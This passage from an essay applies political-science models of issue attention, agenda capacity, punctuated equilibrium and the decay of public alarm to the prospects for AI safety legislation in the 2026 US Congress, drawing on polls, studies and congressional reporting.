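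Downs used the environment as his test case. According to Kostoulas, he placed it about midway through the cycle and expected interest in it to decline more slowly than interest in other problems. He reasoned that people can see dirty air and water, and that journalists can dramatise what people see. But he warned against underestimating how easily the public gets bored with a problem that does not directly threaten most people.

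Part of the forecast came true quickly. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, which reviews about a decade of American polls up to 1977, reports that "pollution/ecology" dropped sharply after 1970 among the problems that people named without prompting, and had largely disappeared by the late 1970s. People named the cost of living and unemployment instead. But when pollsters asked directly about the environment, the answers showed no loss of concern.

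| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing pollution is among the three problems, from a list of ten, that government should attend to most (Gallup) | 17% in 1965 | 53% in 1970 |
| Air pollution is a "very serious" problem (Harris) | 34% in 1973 | 66% in 1976 |
| Water pollution is a "very serious" problem (Harris) | 40% in 1973 | 67% in 1976 |
| Would rather pay higher prices and taxes than have more pollution (Opinion Research Corporation) | 60% in 1975 | 68% in 1977 |
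| Government spends too much on the environment (National Opinion Research Center) | 7% in 1973 | 11% in 1977 |

These figures count against the idea that people lost interest because of the cost. Concern about air pollution almost doubled while the environment was falling off the list of top problems, and willingness to pay went up. Resources attributes the fall to the rise of other issues and to a lack of prominent news coverage after 1972, apart from the occasional oil spill. On this account, other issues crowded out the environment more than the cost discouraged people.

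The evidence is mixed. People can tell a pollster they would pay higher taxes without having to pay them. When asked to choose, 42% preferred more jobs and industrial production, and 29% preferred much less air and water pollution. Support for extra spending on the environment had also fallen slightly by 1977.

After 1970 Congress passed several strong environmental laws, and governments spent billions on controlling pollution. Interest in the environment faded, as Downs predicted, but it lasted long enough to produce binding rules. For AI, the equivalent would be a federal statute passed during one of the peaks in attention.

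Interest in the environment rose and fell several times over the following decades. *Environmental problems and protection* (Dunlap and Scarce, 1991) reported that public support for environmental protection had persisted and had recently risen substantially. By January 1996 only 12% of Americans included air and water pollution among the problems that most concerned them, compared with 47% for crime, according to Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*, which also says that concern had by then become universal. The blog Slate Star Codex found that Google searches for "rainforests" had fallen to about 18% of their 2004 level and searches for "pollution" to 43%. Searches measure attention, so a large fall in them doesn't show whether people have stopped caring.

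Breeman, Timmermans and de Vries (2009), in *Political Attention to Environmental Issues*, judge that Downs's forecast was "only partly true". Public interest in the United States had clear peaks and declines, but political attention did not disappear, and environmental policy-making became fairly stable once specialised institutions existed. They think Downs may have overstated how opportunistically politicians follow the public mood.

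Breeman and colleagues draw their evidence from the Netherlands. Environmental coverage in the newspaper NRC declined from 1990 until 2006, when the climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* opened there and coverage jumped. By early 2009, after the economy had declined, polls showed that public concern had fallen again. Attention in government plans had peaked earlier, in the coalition agreement of 1989, and was much lower in 1994. But parliament kept legislating, taxing fuels in 1992 and accepting emissions trading in 2004. Breeman and colleagues conclude that environmental laws became more important, relative to other laws, while governments were talking about the environment less. Some of this legislation originated in the European Union, since the laws of 2007 put a series of its directives into effect. The EU may have kept the environment on the agenda when Dutch politicians would have dropped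 it.

The Dutch Climate Law of 2019 is harder to explain with the issue-attention cycle. Passing a law in the Netherlands takes about three years, and Kostoulas reports that Breeman and Timmermans predicted in 2008 that attention was unlikely to last that long. Kostoulas argues that attention had already passed a tipping point in 2006, after which enough people cared about the environment to sway the rest. This argument relies on one newspaper's coverage from 1990 to 2020, and a single law could have many causes. Still, the case shows that a law can follow repeated peaks of attention even when no single peak seems long enough to pass one.

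### Issues that rose and stayed

Political scientists have also criticised the model for having too many stages, for ignoring how linked issues can raise or suppress attention to one another, and for neglecting how new institutions can sustain attention. Downs partly answers the last two objections, writing that parts of an old problem can become attached to a new one and that new agencies usually outlive the public's interest. But he treated agencies mainly as leftovers from the peak in public interest, and didn't consider that their reports and hearings give journalists a reason to return to the subject.

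The difficulty of placing AI in one of the five stages supports the criticism of the stages. A simpler model, in which attention rises quickly and then falls to a level above where it began, makes nearly the same predictions and doesn't require anyone to decide whether the public feels euphoric. The five stages also leave out links between issues, which matter for AI. Anger about data centres could lead legislators to notice the risk of losing control of AI when they would otherwise ignore it, or it could use up the time they have for AI.

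Some issues have risen without the fall that the cycle predicts. *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013), a student blog post, summarises an alternative by Kersh and Morone, in which triggers lead step by step to extensive government action, as with tobacco and vaccines. The triggers are social disapproval, research that establishes the danger, self-help movements, hostility towards users, hostility towards the industry, interest-group campaigns and, last, a mass movement. The blogger wonders whether the mass movement could be the start of the cycle Downs described, in which case the two accounts would cover different periods of the same history.

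Tobacco is an important example because it clearly met the condition about benefits. According to *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*, 47% of American adults smoked in 1954, presidents smoked, and cigarette companies advertised heavily. In the early 1950s, well-publicised studies linked smoking to lung cancer and heart disease, but governments brought in few controls that decade. Widespread benefits therefore delayed action on tobacco but did not prevent it.

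AI has only some of the triggers that tobacco had. Researchers are studying the danger, campaign groups exist, and many people distrust the industry. But a self-help movement makes little sense for a risk that individuals can't reduce by changing their habits. Scientists also can't measure the danger by counting deaths, as they did when they compared smokers with non-smokers, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. And a process that took decades for tobacco may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

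Gun control has held attention without leading to as much action. *Why do issues whose time has come stick around* uses it as an example of a lasting issue, unlike issues that rise quickly and then collapse when the problem subsides, people forget it, or policymakers offer a superficial response. The voluntary accord on AI could have the same effect as a superficial response if voters take it as a sign that someone has dealt with the problem.

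Public attention spikes and fades even on lasting issues. Gun policy lost much of its importance to voters within months of the Uvalde shooting, but more than a third still called it extremely important. Guns likely stay on the agenda partly because the two parties disagree about them, so candidates keep bringing them up. The growing gap between Democratic and Republican voters on AI could keep it in politics in the same way, but it could also make a law harder to pass, since many bills need votes from both parties.

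### A recent test on measles coverage

Researchers still use the cycle to interpret news coverage, including coverage of disease. Ahmed (2026), in *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, studied how seven English-language newspapers in Bangladesh reported the country's worst measles outbreak in two decades. He collected 403 headlines from the Internet Archive and used a language model to label each as negative or not, and as threatening, reassuring, blaming or neutral. The model's negativity labels matched human labels 89% of the time on a sample of the headlines.

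The number of headlines rose and fell much as the cycle predicts. Only seven dated from before 2026. There were 32 in March, 160 in April, 172 in May and 32 in June. Part of the June drop was because the archive had not yet saved all the recent pages.

Negative headlines rose from 56% of the total in March to 88% in June, although new cases had peaked in the second week of May. Reassuring headlines reached 22% in April, when the government launched an emergency vaccination campaign, but fell to 3% by June. Ahmed suggests that the coverage followed the total number of deaths, which kept growing after new cases began to fall.

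The finding is weaker than it looks, partly because the June figure rests on 32 headlines. Average daily cases had also fallen by less than a quarter, from 1,277 at the peak to 981 in mid-June, so editors still had good reason to be gloomy. Ahmed interprets the growing emphasis on the threat as the stage in which people recognise the cost, but Downs meant the cost of solving the problem, and a rising death toll is the cost of failing to solve it. The study is therefore better evidence for the rise in attention than for Downs's explanation of the decline.

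Bangladeshi newspapers' coverage of the outbreak suggests that the amount of coverage and its tone can move separately, so a drop in the number of articles about AI risk would not show that journalists had become less worried. AI risk may also be harder to keep in the news. The Bangladeshi newspapers could report a death toll, which kept rising when there was less other news about the outbreak. Journalists who cover loss of control have no such number, so they need a new incident or warning each time they return to the subject.

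## Limited room on the government agenda

An issue can stall even while the public still cares about it and has not become discouraged or bored in the way Downs described, because the institutions that would have to act have room for only a few issues at a time. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, describes problems as competing for places in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and campaign groups. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at once.

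A newspaper has limited pages and reporters, a committee has limited days for hearings, and a campaign group has limited money. Hilgartner and Bosk thought individuals were limited too, since people have little time and sympathy to spare for troubles outside their own lives. These limits change slowly, so the number of problems that get attention depends mostly on them and very little on how many serious problems exist.

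Problems that are dramatic, new or in line with what powerful groups already believe have the best chance of getting attention in arenas such as government and the press. People in each arena also watch the others, so a newspaper story can prompt a hearing, which then gives newspapers another story. As a result, a few problems can fill several arenas at once.

Hilgartner and Bosk also described how different definitions of the same problem compete with each other. AI has many such definitions. In a November letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper (2026) mentioned lost entry-level jobs, energy bills, farmers' water, extreme inequality, war and blackouts. He also asked his party to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides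 Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that in June Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to give the federal government a 50% stake in the major AI firms. All these causes would have to share whatever time the Senate gives to AI.

### Floor time in Congress

The 118th Congress (2023–2024) enacted 274 public laws. Its members introduced roughly 16,000 bills, so fewer than one in fifty became law. No legislature could debate that many bills in two years, but the ratio exaggerates the shortage of time, because members introduce many bills only to make a point and leaders fold others into larger packages.

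An uncontested bill takes very little time. The House can pass one after 40 minutes of debate if two-thirds of those voting agree, and the Senate can pass one in moments if nobody objects. Many of the 274 laws did little more than name a post office or a veterans' clinic. Congress can therefore pass many low-profile laws that its leaders hardly think about, which is a serious objection to the idea that a crowded agenda prevents action on AI.

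A contested bill can take up a week or more of the Senate's time. Opponents can force a vote to end debate, which needs 60 senators to pass, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Each vote comes after a waiting period and can be followed by another 30 hours of debate. The majority leader has to decide what to drop to make room for the bill.

Opposition and lack of time are hard to separate as reasons a bill fails. Opponents can make a bill take longer, and leaders may then decide they don't have time for it. A senator who would lose a straight vote on an AI law might still stop it this way.

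Sponsors can avoid the need for separate floor time by attaching their bill to one that Congress has to pass. In November 2026 lawmakers tried this with limits on chip exports, after a month of headlines about Nvidia's chief executive. According to Lau and colleagues, they circulated language from four chip bills for the annual defence authorisation bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions. This approach still requires the agreement of the few people who decide what goes into the final text. An AI safety rule could be attached in the same way if it first attracted similar agreement.

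Congressional committees have much more capacity than the full chambers because they work in parallel. Congress has more than thirty standing committees, so one can draft an AI bill while another holds hearings on farm subsidies. Leaders and the full chambers mostly take up contested matters one at a time, so issues that need their attention have to wait.

Congress had plenty of AI specialists in 2026. In June Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft framework. A commission of House Democrats rejected it the same day and promised its own by the end of the year, Roll Call reports. Trahan was reworking her bill in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Zoe Lofgren, who is set to chair the House science committee, named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s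 science cuts ‘more difficult’*. She also has a long list of Trump administration decisions to investigate, so even a specialist committee may not have much time for AI.

### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it refers to species that stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) they argued that public policy changes in the same way. A small community of officials, legislators and interest groups runs each area of policy, and its members share a view of what the area is for. Information that doesn't fit this view seems irrelevant to them.

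In Jones and Baumgartner's examples, people who worked on pesticides once ignored the environment because they wanted to grow more food, and people who worked on civilian nuclear power saw it as scientific progress. Such arrangements can last for decades, until outsiders bring the ignored information to a different committee, agency or court. Policy then changes a lot at once, partly because the people in charge had refused to make smaller changes earlier.

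*The Politics of Attention* turned this into a general theory of how governments respond to information. According to the older theory, incrementalism, policymakers make small adjustments to the previous year's policies. Jones and Baumgartner object that incrementalism tacitly assumes governments respond to information in proportion to its importance. In practice, people overlook signals that don't fit their expectations, and a law or budget needs the consent of many people. Because of this friction, small signals have no effect until they add up to enough to overcome it.

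Friction makes budget changes less frequent but larger. Suppose that each year new information justifies either adding $3 million to a $100 million programme or cutting $3 million from it, with even odds. A government that responded in proportion would change the budget by $3 million every year. Now suppose that officials leave the budget alone until the changes they have put off come to a net $9 million in either direction, and then make them all at once. Reaching that point takes nine years on average, so the budget would stay the same in about eight years out of nine and change by $9 million in the other.

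Both governments receive the same information, and their yearly changes have the same standard deviation, a measure of spread, of $3 million. But on a bell curve with that spread, a change of $9 million or more would occur about once in 370 years, while with friction one occurs about every nine years. Statisticians call a distribution with so many extreme values fat-tailed.

Jones and Baumgartner looked for this pattern in yearly changes to US federal spending since the Second World War. They found many tiny changes, fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would have, and many more very large ones. They also found that the pattern was weaker for decisions that are easy to make, such as holding a hearing, and stronger for laws and budgets, which more people have to agree on. One would expect this difference if institutional friction were the cause.

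Large shocks could also produce fat tails without any friction. A war justifies a sudden rise in defence spending, so even a government that responded in exact proportion would show a jump in its budget. Jones and Baumgartner answer that the flow of information doesn't have to be smooth, as long as governments process it proportionately. Officials draw on many sources, so one odd signal should usually make little difference to the total. This answer is reasonable for most programmes in most years, but less so for a war.

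The theory describes how often large changes happen, but it can't predict when one will come or what it will do. For AI, a sudden change could remove rules as well as create them. Trahan and Obernolte's draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing their own laws on AI development. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, also wanted federal law to override state AI laws. A week of intense congressional attention to AI could therefore leave the United States with fewer binding AI rules than before.

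### Fading or building up

Downs's cycle and punctuated equilibrium lead to different forecasts for an issue on which no law has passed. If Downs is right, the public loses interest, and the chance of a strong law falls with each quiet year. If friction is delaying action, unmet demands may build up during the quiet years, and the law that finally passes may be stronger than any that failed. Both could be true, since Downs was mainly describing the public and Jones and Baumgartner were describing what governments do, so a government could pass a major law just after public interest had peaked.

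Changes to AI proposals while they wait for a place on the agenda offer a rough test of whether pressure for action builds up. Demands on Congress seem to have grown in 2026. Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. By November, according to Lau and colleagues, she wanted to override only state laws weaker than her own bill, and she had added audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement. These changes are consistent with growing pressure, but Democrats had also just won both chambers of Congress, and a new majority would explain a bolder bill just as well.

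Punctuated equilibrium is difficult to test on any single issue, because someone who believes in it can count every quiet period as stability and every big law as a punctuation. Downs's stages have the same weakness. The evidence for punctuated equilibrium comes from patterns across large numbers of budget changes. The theory makes a sudden AI law less surprising, but gives no reason to expect one in a particular year.

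Waiting for pressure to build may also be more dangerous with AI than with most problems. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, a government that acts late would have to regulate systems it understands less well than earlier ones.

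### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon's 1984 account of agenda-setting explains more about timing. He started from the idea that government is a kind of organised anarchy, in which the people involved come and go, have little time and often don't know what they want. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) summarises the three partly independent "streams" that Kingdon thought ran through government.

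1. In the problem stream, events, statistics and feedback on existing programmes persuade people that a condition needs government action.
2. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. Ideas survive if they are technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who have to accept them.
3. In the political stream, the national mood, the activity of interest groups and the make-up of the government determine what leaders are open to.

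A policy window opens briefly when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide. An election or a focusing event, such as a serious accident, can open one. Kingdon gave a large role to "policy entrepreneurs", people who put effort into an idea and connect it to a problem when they see the chance. They often have the proposal before the problem appears.

AI may already have had one such window. In 2023, Senate Democrats formed a working group and brought technology leaders to Congress. The bipartisan group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move*. No law on AI safety followed. In Kingdon's terms, the Senate had recognised the problem and the political mood was fairly open, but there was no bill that enough people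 were ready to pass. The mood then changed, and President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI soon after returning to office.

The midterms changed the political stream again. More proposals were ready this time, though Democrats hadn't agreed on one. Hickenlooper asked the next majority leader for a "day-one plan", which is sensible if the window will be short. But Kingdon's framework can make a failure look like bad timing when someone rejected the proposal. Trump keeps his veto in the new Congress and has said that little regulation is needed, so a well-timed bill could still fail.

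### Which part of AI gets a place

Schiff used Kingdon's framework to study 63 documents on AI strategy that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. He coded the problems, solutions and events they mentioned to see whether the government saw AI mainly as an economic and geopolitical matter or gave equal weight to its social and ethical effects. The documents mentioned ethics often, especially in broad statements of aims, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and competition with other countries. Most specific proposals were about research funding, access to data, military uses and training more skilled workers.

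The officials who worked on AI look like one of the policy communities that Baumgartner and Jones described. They had inherited the aims of innovation policy and tended to interpret ethical concerns in those terms. For example, they treated trust as a way to get more consumers to adopt AI. Schiff suggests several reasons why ethical statements often led to no action. Privacy may have done better because people believed it had technical fixes, while inequality may have clashed with what American policymakers found acceptable. Agencies may also have fallen back on their usual methods when applying a government-wide statement.

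He calls these explanations preliminary, and the documents predate the chatbots that made AI a subject of everyday conversation. His "ethics" also covers privacy, fairness and transparency, which are very different from losing control of AI. The study still shows that an issue can get an official place on the agenda while people working on it leave out a large part of the problem. On his reasoning, a risk needs a concrete and acceptable solution to get further. Outside audits may now be such a solution for AI safety. The voluntary accord with the White House includes them, and Hickenlooper wants rules that support independent evaluation.

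*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether the public influences what Congress pays attention to. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public messages on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He sorted them by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition, and tested whether a rise in one group's messages went with a rise in another's.

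| Subject of the messages | Change in Congress's messages when public messages rise by one standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship, so the results for ethics and competition could easily be chance. Congress had very little effect on the public in return, around 2%. In a further model that allowed for delays and included the newspaper, the public also led Congress on AI in general but not on its ethics. Schiff cites earlier research on 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, so its lead on AI in general is unusual.

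A 22% rise is only about one and a half extra messages a week from the whole of Congress, and posting a message is much easier than passing a law. People who post with the hashtag #AI are also not typical voters. Schiff warns that outside events could have caused both groups to post more, so the results can't establish cause and effect.

The 13% effect for ethics might be chance, but that doesn't prove the public has no influence on the subject, especially when Congress posted so little about it. Over the three years, ethics went from almost none of Congress's messages on AI to about half of them, while its share of the public's messages rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have got their interest from elsewhere, perhaps from experts, campaigners or the press. This suggests that advocates of rules on loss of control could get legislators' attention before the public ranks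 the risk highly, though legislators might not then spend floor time on it.

The change in Britain was more dramatic. New AI models in late 2022 and early 2023 led to widespread concern about "existential threats" to humanity, and *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the UK government changed its approach to AI in response to this sense of crisis. In March 2023 the government published a "pro-innovation" white paper that left AI to existing regulators. By November it was hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and setting up an AI Safety Institute.

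Both the speed of this change and what the government changed fit punctuated equilibrium. Ministers could hold a summit and create an institute without passing a new law, so they faced little institutional friction. They did not follow the summit with a law binding frontier developers, which would have taken much more parliamentary time. Framing AI as a threat to humanity may have succeeded partly because hosting the summit also served the government's economic ambition to make Britain a leader in AI.

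### Who owns AI in Congress

Late in 2026 members of Congress argued about whether AI should have its own committee. Each standing committee can write bills only on subjects within its jurisdiction, and its chair largely decides which bills get a hearing. The commerce, science, intelligence, labour and finance committees can each claim part of AI, but none has jurisdiction over all of it.

*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported in September that Senator Ben Ray Luján wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy. A chamber sets up a select committee for a special subject, usually with members from other committees. Hickenlooper took up the idea in November, saying such a committee could complement the existing ones while keeping a "constant spotlight on AI". Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was running against Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats,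 supported a joint committee of both chambers because AI affects so many areas of life.

Senators who chair committees, or expect to, were less keen. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the finance committee, told reporters he wanted to see specifics, and Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea, WFTV reports. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, Hakeem Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel, and incoming committee leaders reportedly lobbied against it a month later.

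Busy committee chairs wanted to keep AI within their own committees, though a simple version of the scarcity argument implies that they should have been happy to hand over such a difficult issue. AI evidently had enough prestige by then for committee leaders to compete over it, and lawmakers were already claiming parts of it to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes planned inquiries and demands for information about Google's dealings with schools, the surveillance tools of Homeland Security contractors and Nvidia's chips. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its chairman had left the committee out of interviews with Nvidia executives. Congress seems to lack floor time and agreement between committees more than it lacks members who want to work on AI.

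A select committee could ease that shortage if it had the power to write bills. When a House bill touches on several jurisdictions, the Speaker can send it to several committees, and each can delay it or demand changes. A single committee responsible for frontier AI would remove some of those steps. A committee that could only hold hearings and write reports would leave them all in place and give legislators more to read, which by Herbert Simon's test would add to the shortage of attention. Hickenlooper's spotlight might still be worth having for the press coverage that regular hearings bring.

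Giving one committee control of AI would also make its chair very powerful. Jones and Baumgartner open their book with James Inhofe, who told the Senate in 2003, while chairing its environment committee, that catastrophic global warming was "a hoax". If someone with similar views about AI chaired the only committee responsible for it, advocates could not take their case to another chair, as they could if several committees were involved. In June, Scalise preferred that AI legislation come from the Energy and Commerce Committee rather than from Obernolte, which shows that leaders care who writes the bill.

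Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December and has not said whether he supports a separate committee. His spokeswoman had said that he was working on an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, which suggests that he will rely on existing committees.

The House tried something similar on climate change in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on energy independence and global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected that it intruded on his committee's jurisdiction, and the new committee had no power to write legislation. Energy and Commerce produced the climate bill that the House passed in 2009, after Dingell had lost the chair. The Senate never voted on the bill.

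## How quickly alarm fades after an event

Committees and party leaders often take up a neglected subject because something has just gone wrong. John Kingdon called these focusing events, and his examples included crises, disasters, symbols that catch on and policymakers' own experiences. If alarm fades before a bill is ready, the bill has to compete again with everything else on the calendar.

### What makes an event a focusing event

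Kingdon's definition of a focusing event was loose, so the political scientist Thomas Birkland tightened it in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, quotes his version. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular place or group of people, or reveals that such harm is possible in future. The public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time.

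Birkland called focusing events "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention one will get. Many disasters bring bad headlines and official statements for a while, and then the government carries on as before. He found that events change policy mainly where an organised community is ready to use them. After earthquakes, for instance, seismologists and engineers could press for research and building standards they already wanted. There was no comparable group of experts for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief money.

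The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 led to the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock. School shootings also reach the agenda, but they seldom change policy. On a subject this divisive, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to keep other accounts off the agenda.

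Officials also benefit when a disaster is sudden, because they can blame chance for something nobody could have foreseen. They would not have that excuse after an AI disaster, because scientists and company heads have publicly warned of one since 2023. Officials and developers might therefore spend the first weeks disputing what had happened.

Covid-19 was a huge crisis, but it did not fit the definition because experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded over months and across the whole world. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in the New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020, and found that the pandemic profoundly affected both. But by early 2021, governments had not yet learned much from it that they could apply to similar hazards.

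The risk of losing control of AI may also become visible gradually, through test results and small incidents. This could still lead to a law. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events tend not to open windows for policy change, and that these windows open more often after experience has built up over several events.

### Measuring the decline

Researchers measure how attention fades by counting page views, news stories or social media posts after an event. The simplest summary is a half-life, the time attention takes to fall by half. But a single half-life rarely describes the whole decline, because attention usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

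Cristian Candia and colleagues captured this shape in 2019 with a sum of two curves, which Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, restate:

S(t) = C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt)

S(t) is the attention something receives t years after it appears. C₁ and C₂ are the starting sizes of two kinds of attention, and α and β are the rates at which they shrink. Communicative memory, sustained by conversation, shrinks quickly, while cultural memory, sustained by books and other records, shrinks slowly. Candia and colleagues fitted the curve to citations of papers and patents and to online attention to songs, films and biographies.

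In their model, some of the talk turns into records. Each year the talk loses a share p to forgetting and a share r to records, while the records lose a share q. If attention starts with N units of talk and no records, then

S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + re^(−qt)]

The last term produces the long tail. When r is small compared with p, doubling r roughly doubles the tail. In politics, the equivalent of r might be the share of talk that ends up in inquiries, permanent agencies and yearly reports. Nobody fitted the model to political issues, but Downs expected something similar when he wrote that programmes outlive the public interest that created them.

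Candia's curve runs over years, too slow for news of an accident. Igarashi and colleagues therefore looked at daily visits to English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people between 2015 and 2020. They kept the fast exponential part of Candia's curve and replaced the slow part with a power law, in which attention at time t is proportional to t^(−α). They attribute the fast part to readers with a passing interest and the slow part to readers with a lasting one.

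The fast part shrank at a rate of about 0.4 a day, so it halved in less than two days and was almost gone after ten. The slow part had an exponent of about 0.3, so it lost only about a fifth of its size each time the number of days since the peak doubled. It overtook the fast part after 10 or 11 days in all five categories.

The team left out articles that never reached 1,000 views a day, so they measured how attention fades only for events that drew at least that much. For murders and deaths, a simpler formula had a slightly better median fit, so the two-speed pattern is better supported than the exact curve.

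*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) models attention after the deaths of 2,362 public figures as a quickly fading burst on top of a constant level. The burst fell below the constant level after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter. In the fitted model, the constant level was about 3% of first-day news coverage. The figures had built up this level during their lives, which suggests that attention to an issue a month after an accident may depend more on how much it received beforehand than on the size of the shock.

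Attention may also be fading faster than it used to. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) found that a hashtag stayed among Twitter's 50 most used for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags peaked at about the same level of use as before, but they rose and fell faster. Books, films, Google searches and Reddit comments showed the same trend, while scientific citations and Wikipedia visits barely did. Attention on social media may have sped up without specialists losing interest any sooner.

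The researchers explain the speed-up with a model in which a topic grows as people copy what others are discussing, and shrinks as they tire of it and newer topics compete for their limited attention. In the model, even a topic with no competitors rises and falls. Late in its decline, its half-life is ln 2 divided by the rate at which people produce content about it, so doubling that rate halves the half-life. Boredom alone could therefore end a wave of alarm about AI, even when there is no other crisis. The model fits the Twitter data well, but other mechanisms might too.

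### News after mass shootings

American mass shootings are a good test of how long news coverage lasts, because there have been many and each has an exact date. *Mass Murder and the Mass Media* (Schildkraut, 2018) examines New York Times coverage of 91 shootings between 2000 and 2012. Schildkraut writes that coverage of a shooting typically lasts days, or weeks in extreme cases.

The Trace (2018), a newsroom that covers gun violence, reports that news about gun control peaked on average at about 2% of all articles in the first few days after a shooting and was close to its usual level after about two weeks. Cable news coverage fell quickly even after the Las Vegas shooting of 1 October 2017. The Trace found that 0.31% of sentences on cable news mentioned the shooting by 7 October, falling to 0.03% two weeks after the shooting. A tenfold drop in about eight days implies a half-life of roughly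 two and a half days.

Coverage of the Parkland school shooting of February 2018 lasted longer. It peaked at 4% of all articles and took nearly three weeks to fall below 2%. A student walkout and the March for Our Lives then brought new attention in March. The students were an organised group with a demand, and Florida's legislature passed a gun law about three weeks after the shooting, which is consistent with Birkland's finding.

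Politicians can also revive coverage. After a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, stories about gun control tailed off within a few weeks, according to The Monkey Cage's *Will the Media Treat Navy Yard Like Newtown?* (2013), which drew on more than 500 news outlets. Gun control returned to the front page in January, when President Obama issued executive actions on guns, and again in April, when a bill on background checks reached the Senate. The Senate rejected the bill, and a year after the shooting coverage was back to its level before the shooting, Good Authority reports.

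The political scientist Danny Hayes explains these revivals by arguing, in an extract reprinted by his colleague John Sides, that journalists find it hard to make a story out of agreement, so they keep covering a policy only while the parties fight about it in public. He told Poynter, a journalism institute, that he doubts coverage alone makes legislators act, though he thinks change usually needs it. If he is right, the voluntary accord between President Trump and the technology chiefs may have shortened news coverage of AI risk, because the two sides appeared to agree.

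The measurements cover different activities, so nobody should average them.

| Activity | How fast attention fell |
|---|---|
| Using a top hashtag on Twitter in 2016 (Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues) | Left the top 50 after 11.9 hours on average |
| Reading Wikipedia articles on disasters, attacks and deaths (Igarashi and colleagues) | Fast part halved in under two days, and the slow part dominated after 10 or 11 |
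| Mentioning the Las Vegas shooting on cable news (The Trace) | Halved about every two and a half days in the second week |
| Writing news about gun control after a typical mass shooting (The Trace) | Near its usual level after about two weeks |
| Mentioning a public figure in the news after their death (*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*) | Fading part smaller than the constant part after 14 days |

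### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why the rate of decay matters so much to a bill. Suppose an AI accident raises political attention to 100 on some scale, attention then halves every six weeks, and a bill can move only while attention is above 25. Attention falls to 50 after six weeks and to 25 after twelve, so the window lasts 6 × log2(100/25) = 12 weeks. (Here log2 is the number of halvings between the peak and the threshold.)

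If the accident causes twice as much alarm, attention starts at 200 instead of 100 and takes one more six-week halving to fall to 25. This extends the window for action by only six weeks, from 12 to 18.

Suppose instead that a second, equal accident happens in week 10. About 31 points of attention remain from the first, so the total jumps to about 131 and stays above 25 until about week 24.

| Case | Weeks above the threshold | Bill that needs 40 weeks | Bill drafted beforehand that needs 10 weeks |
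|---|---|---|---|
| One accident | 12 | Fails | Passes |
| One accident with twice the alarm | 18 | Fails | Passes |
| Two equal accidents, ten weeks apart | About 24 | Fails | Passes |

Increasing alarm is a very inefficient way to save the 40-week bill, because a single accident would have to push attention to about 2,500, or 25 times as high. If attention had a half-life of 20 weeks, the bill would survive with no extra alarm. Drafting the bill in advance or dropping the provisions that take longest to negotiate would also work.

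If equal accidents kept happening at least every 14 weeks or so, attention would eventually stop falling below 25, because each would add to the attention remaining from earlier ones. But the public might get used to them, and each would then add less than the one before.

The invented half-life of six weeks is longer than the measured ones. If legislators' interest faded as quickly as cable news coverage of Las Vegas did, the window for action would last about five days, and almost no accident could lead to a law. Some accidents do lead to laws, so legislators must either stay interested for longer than television does or need less attention to keep working.

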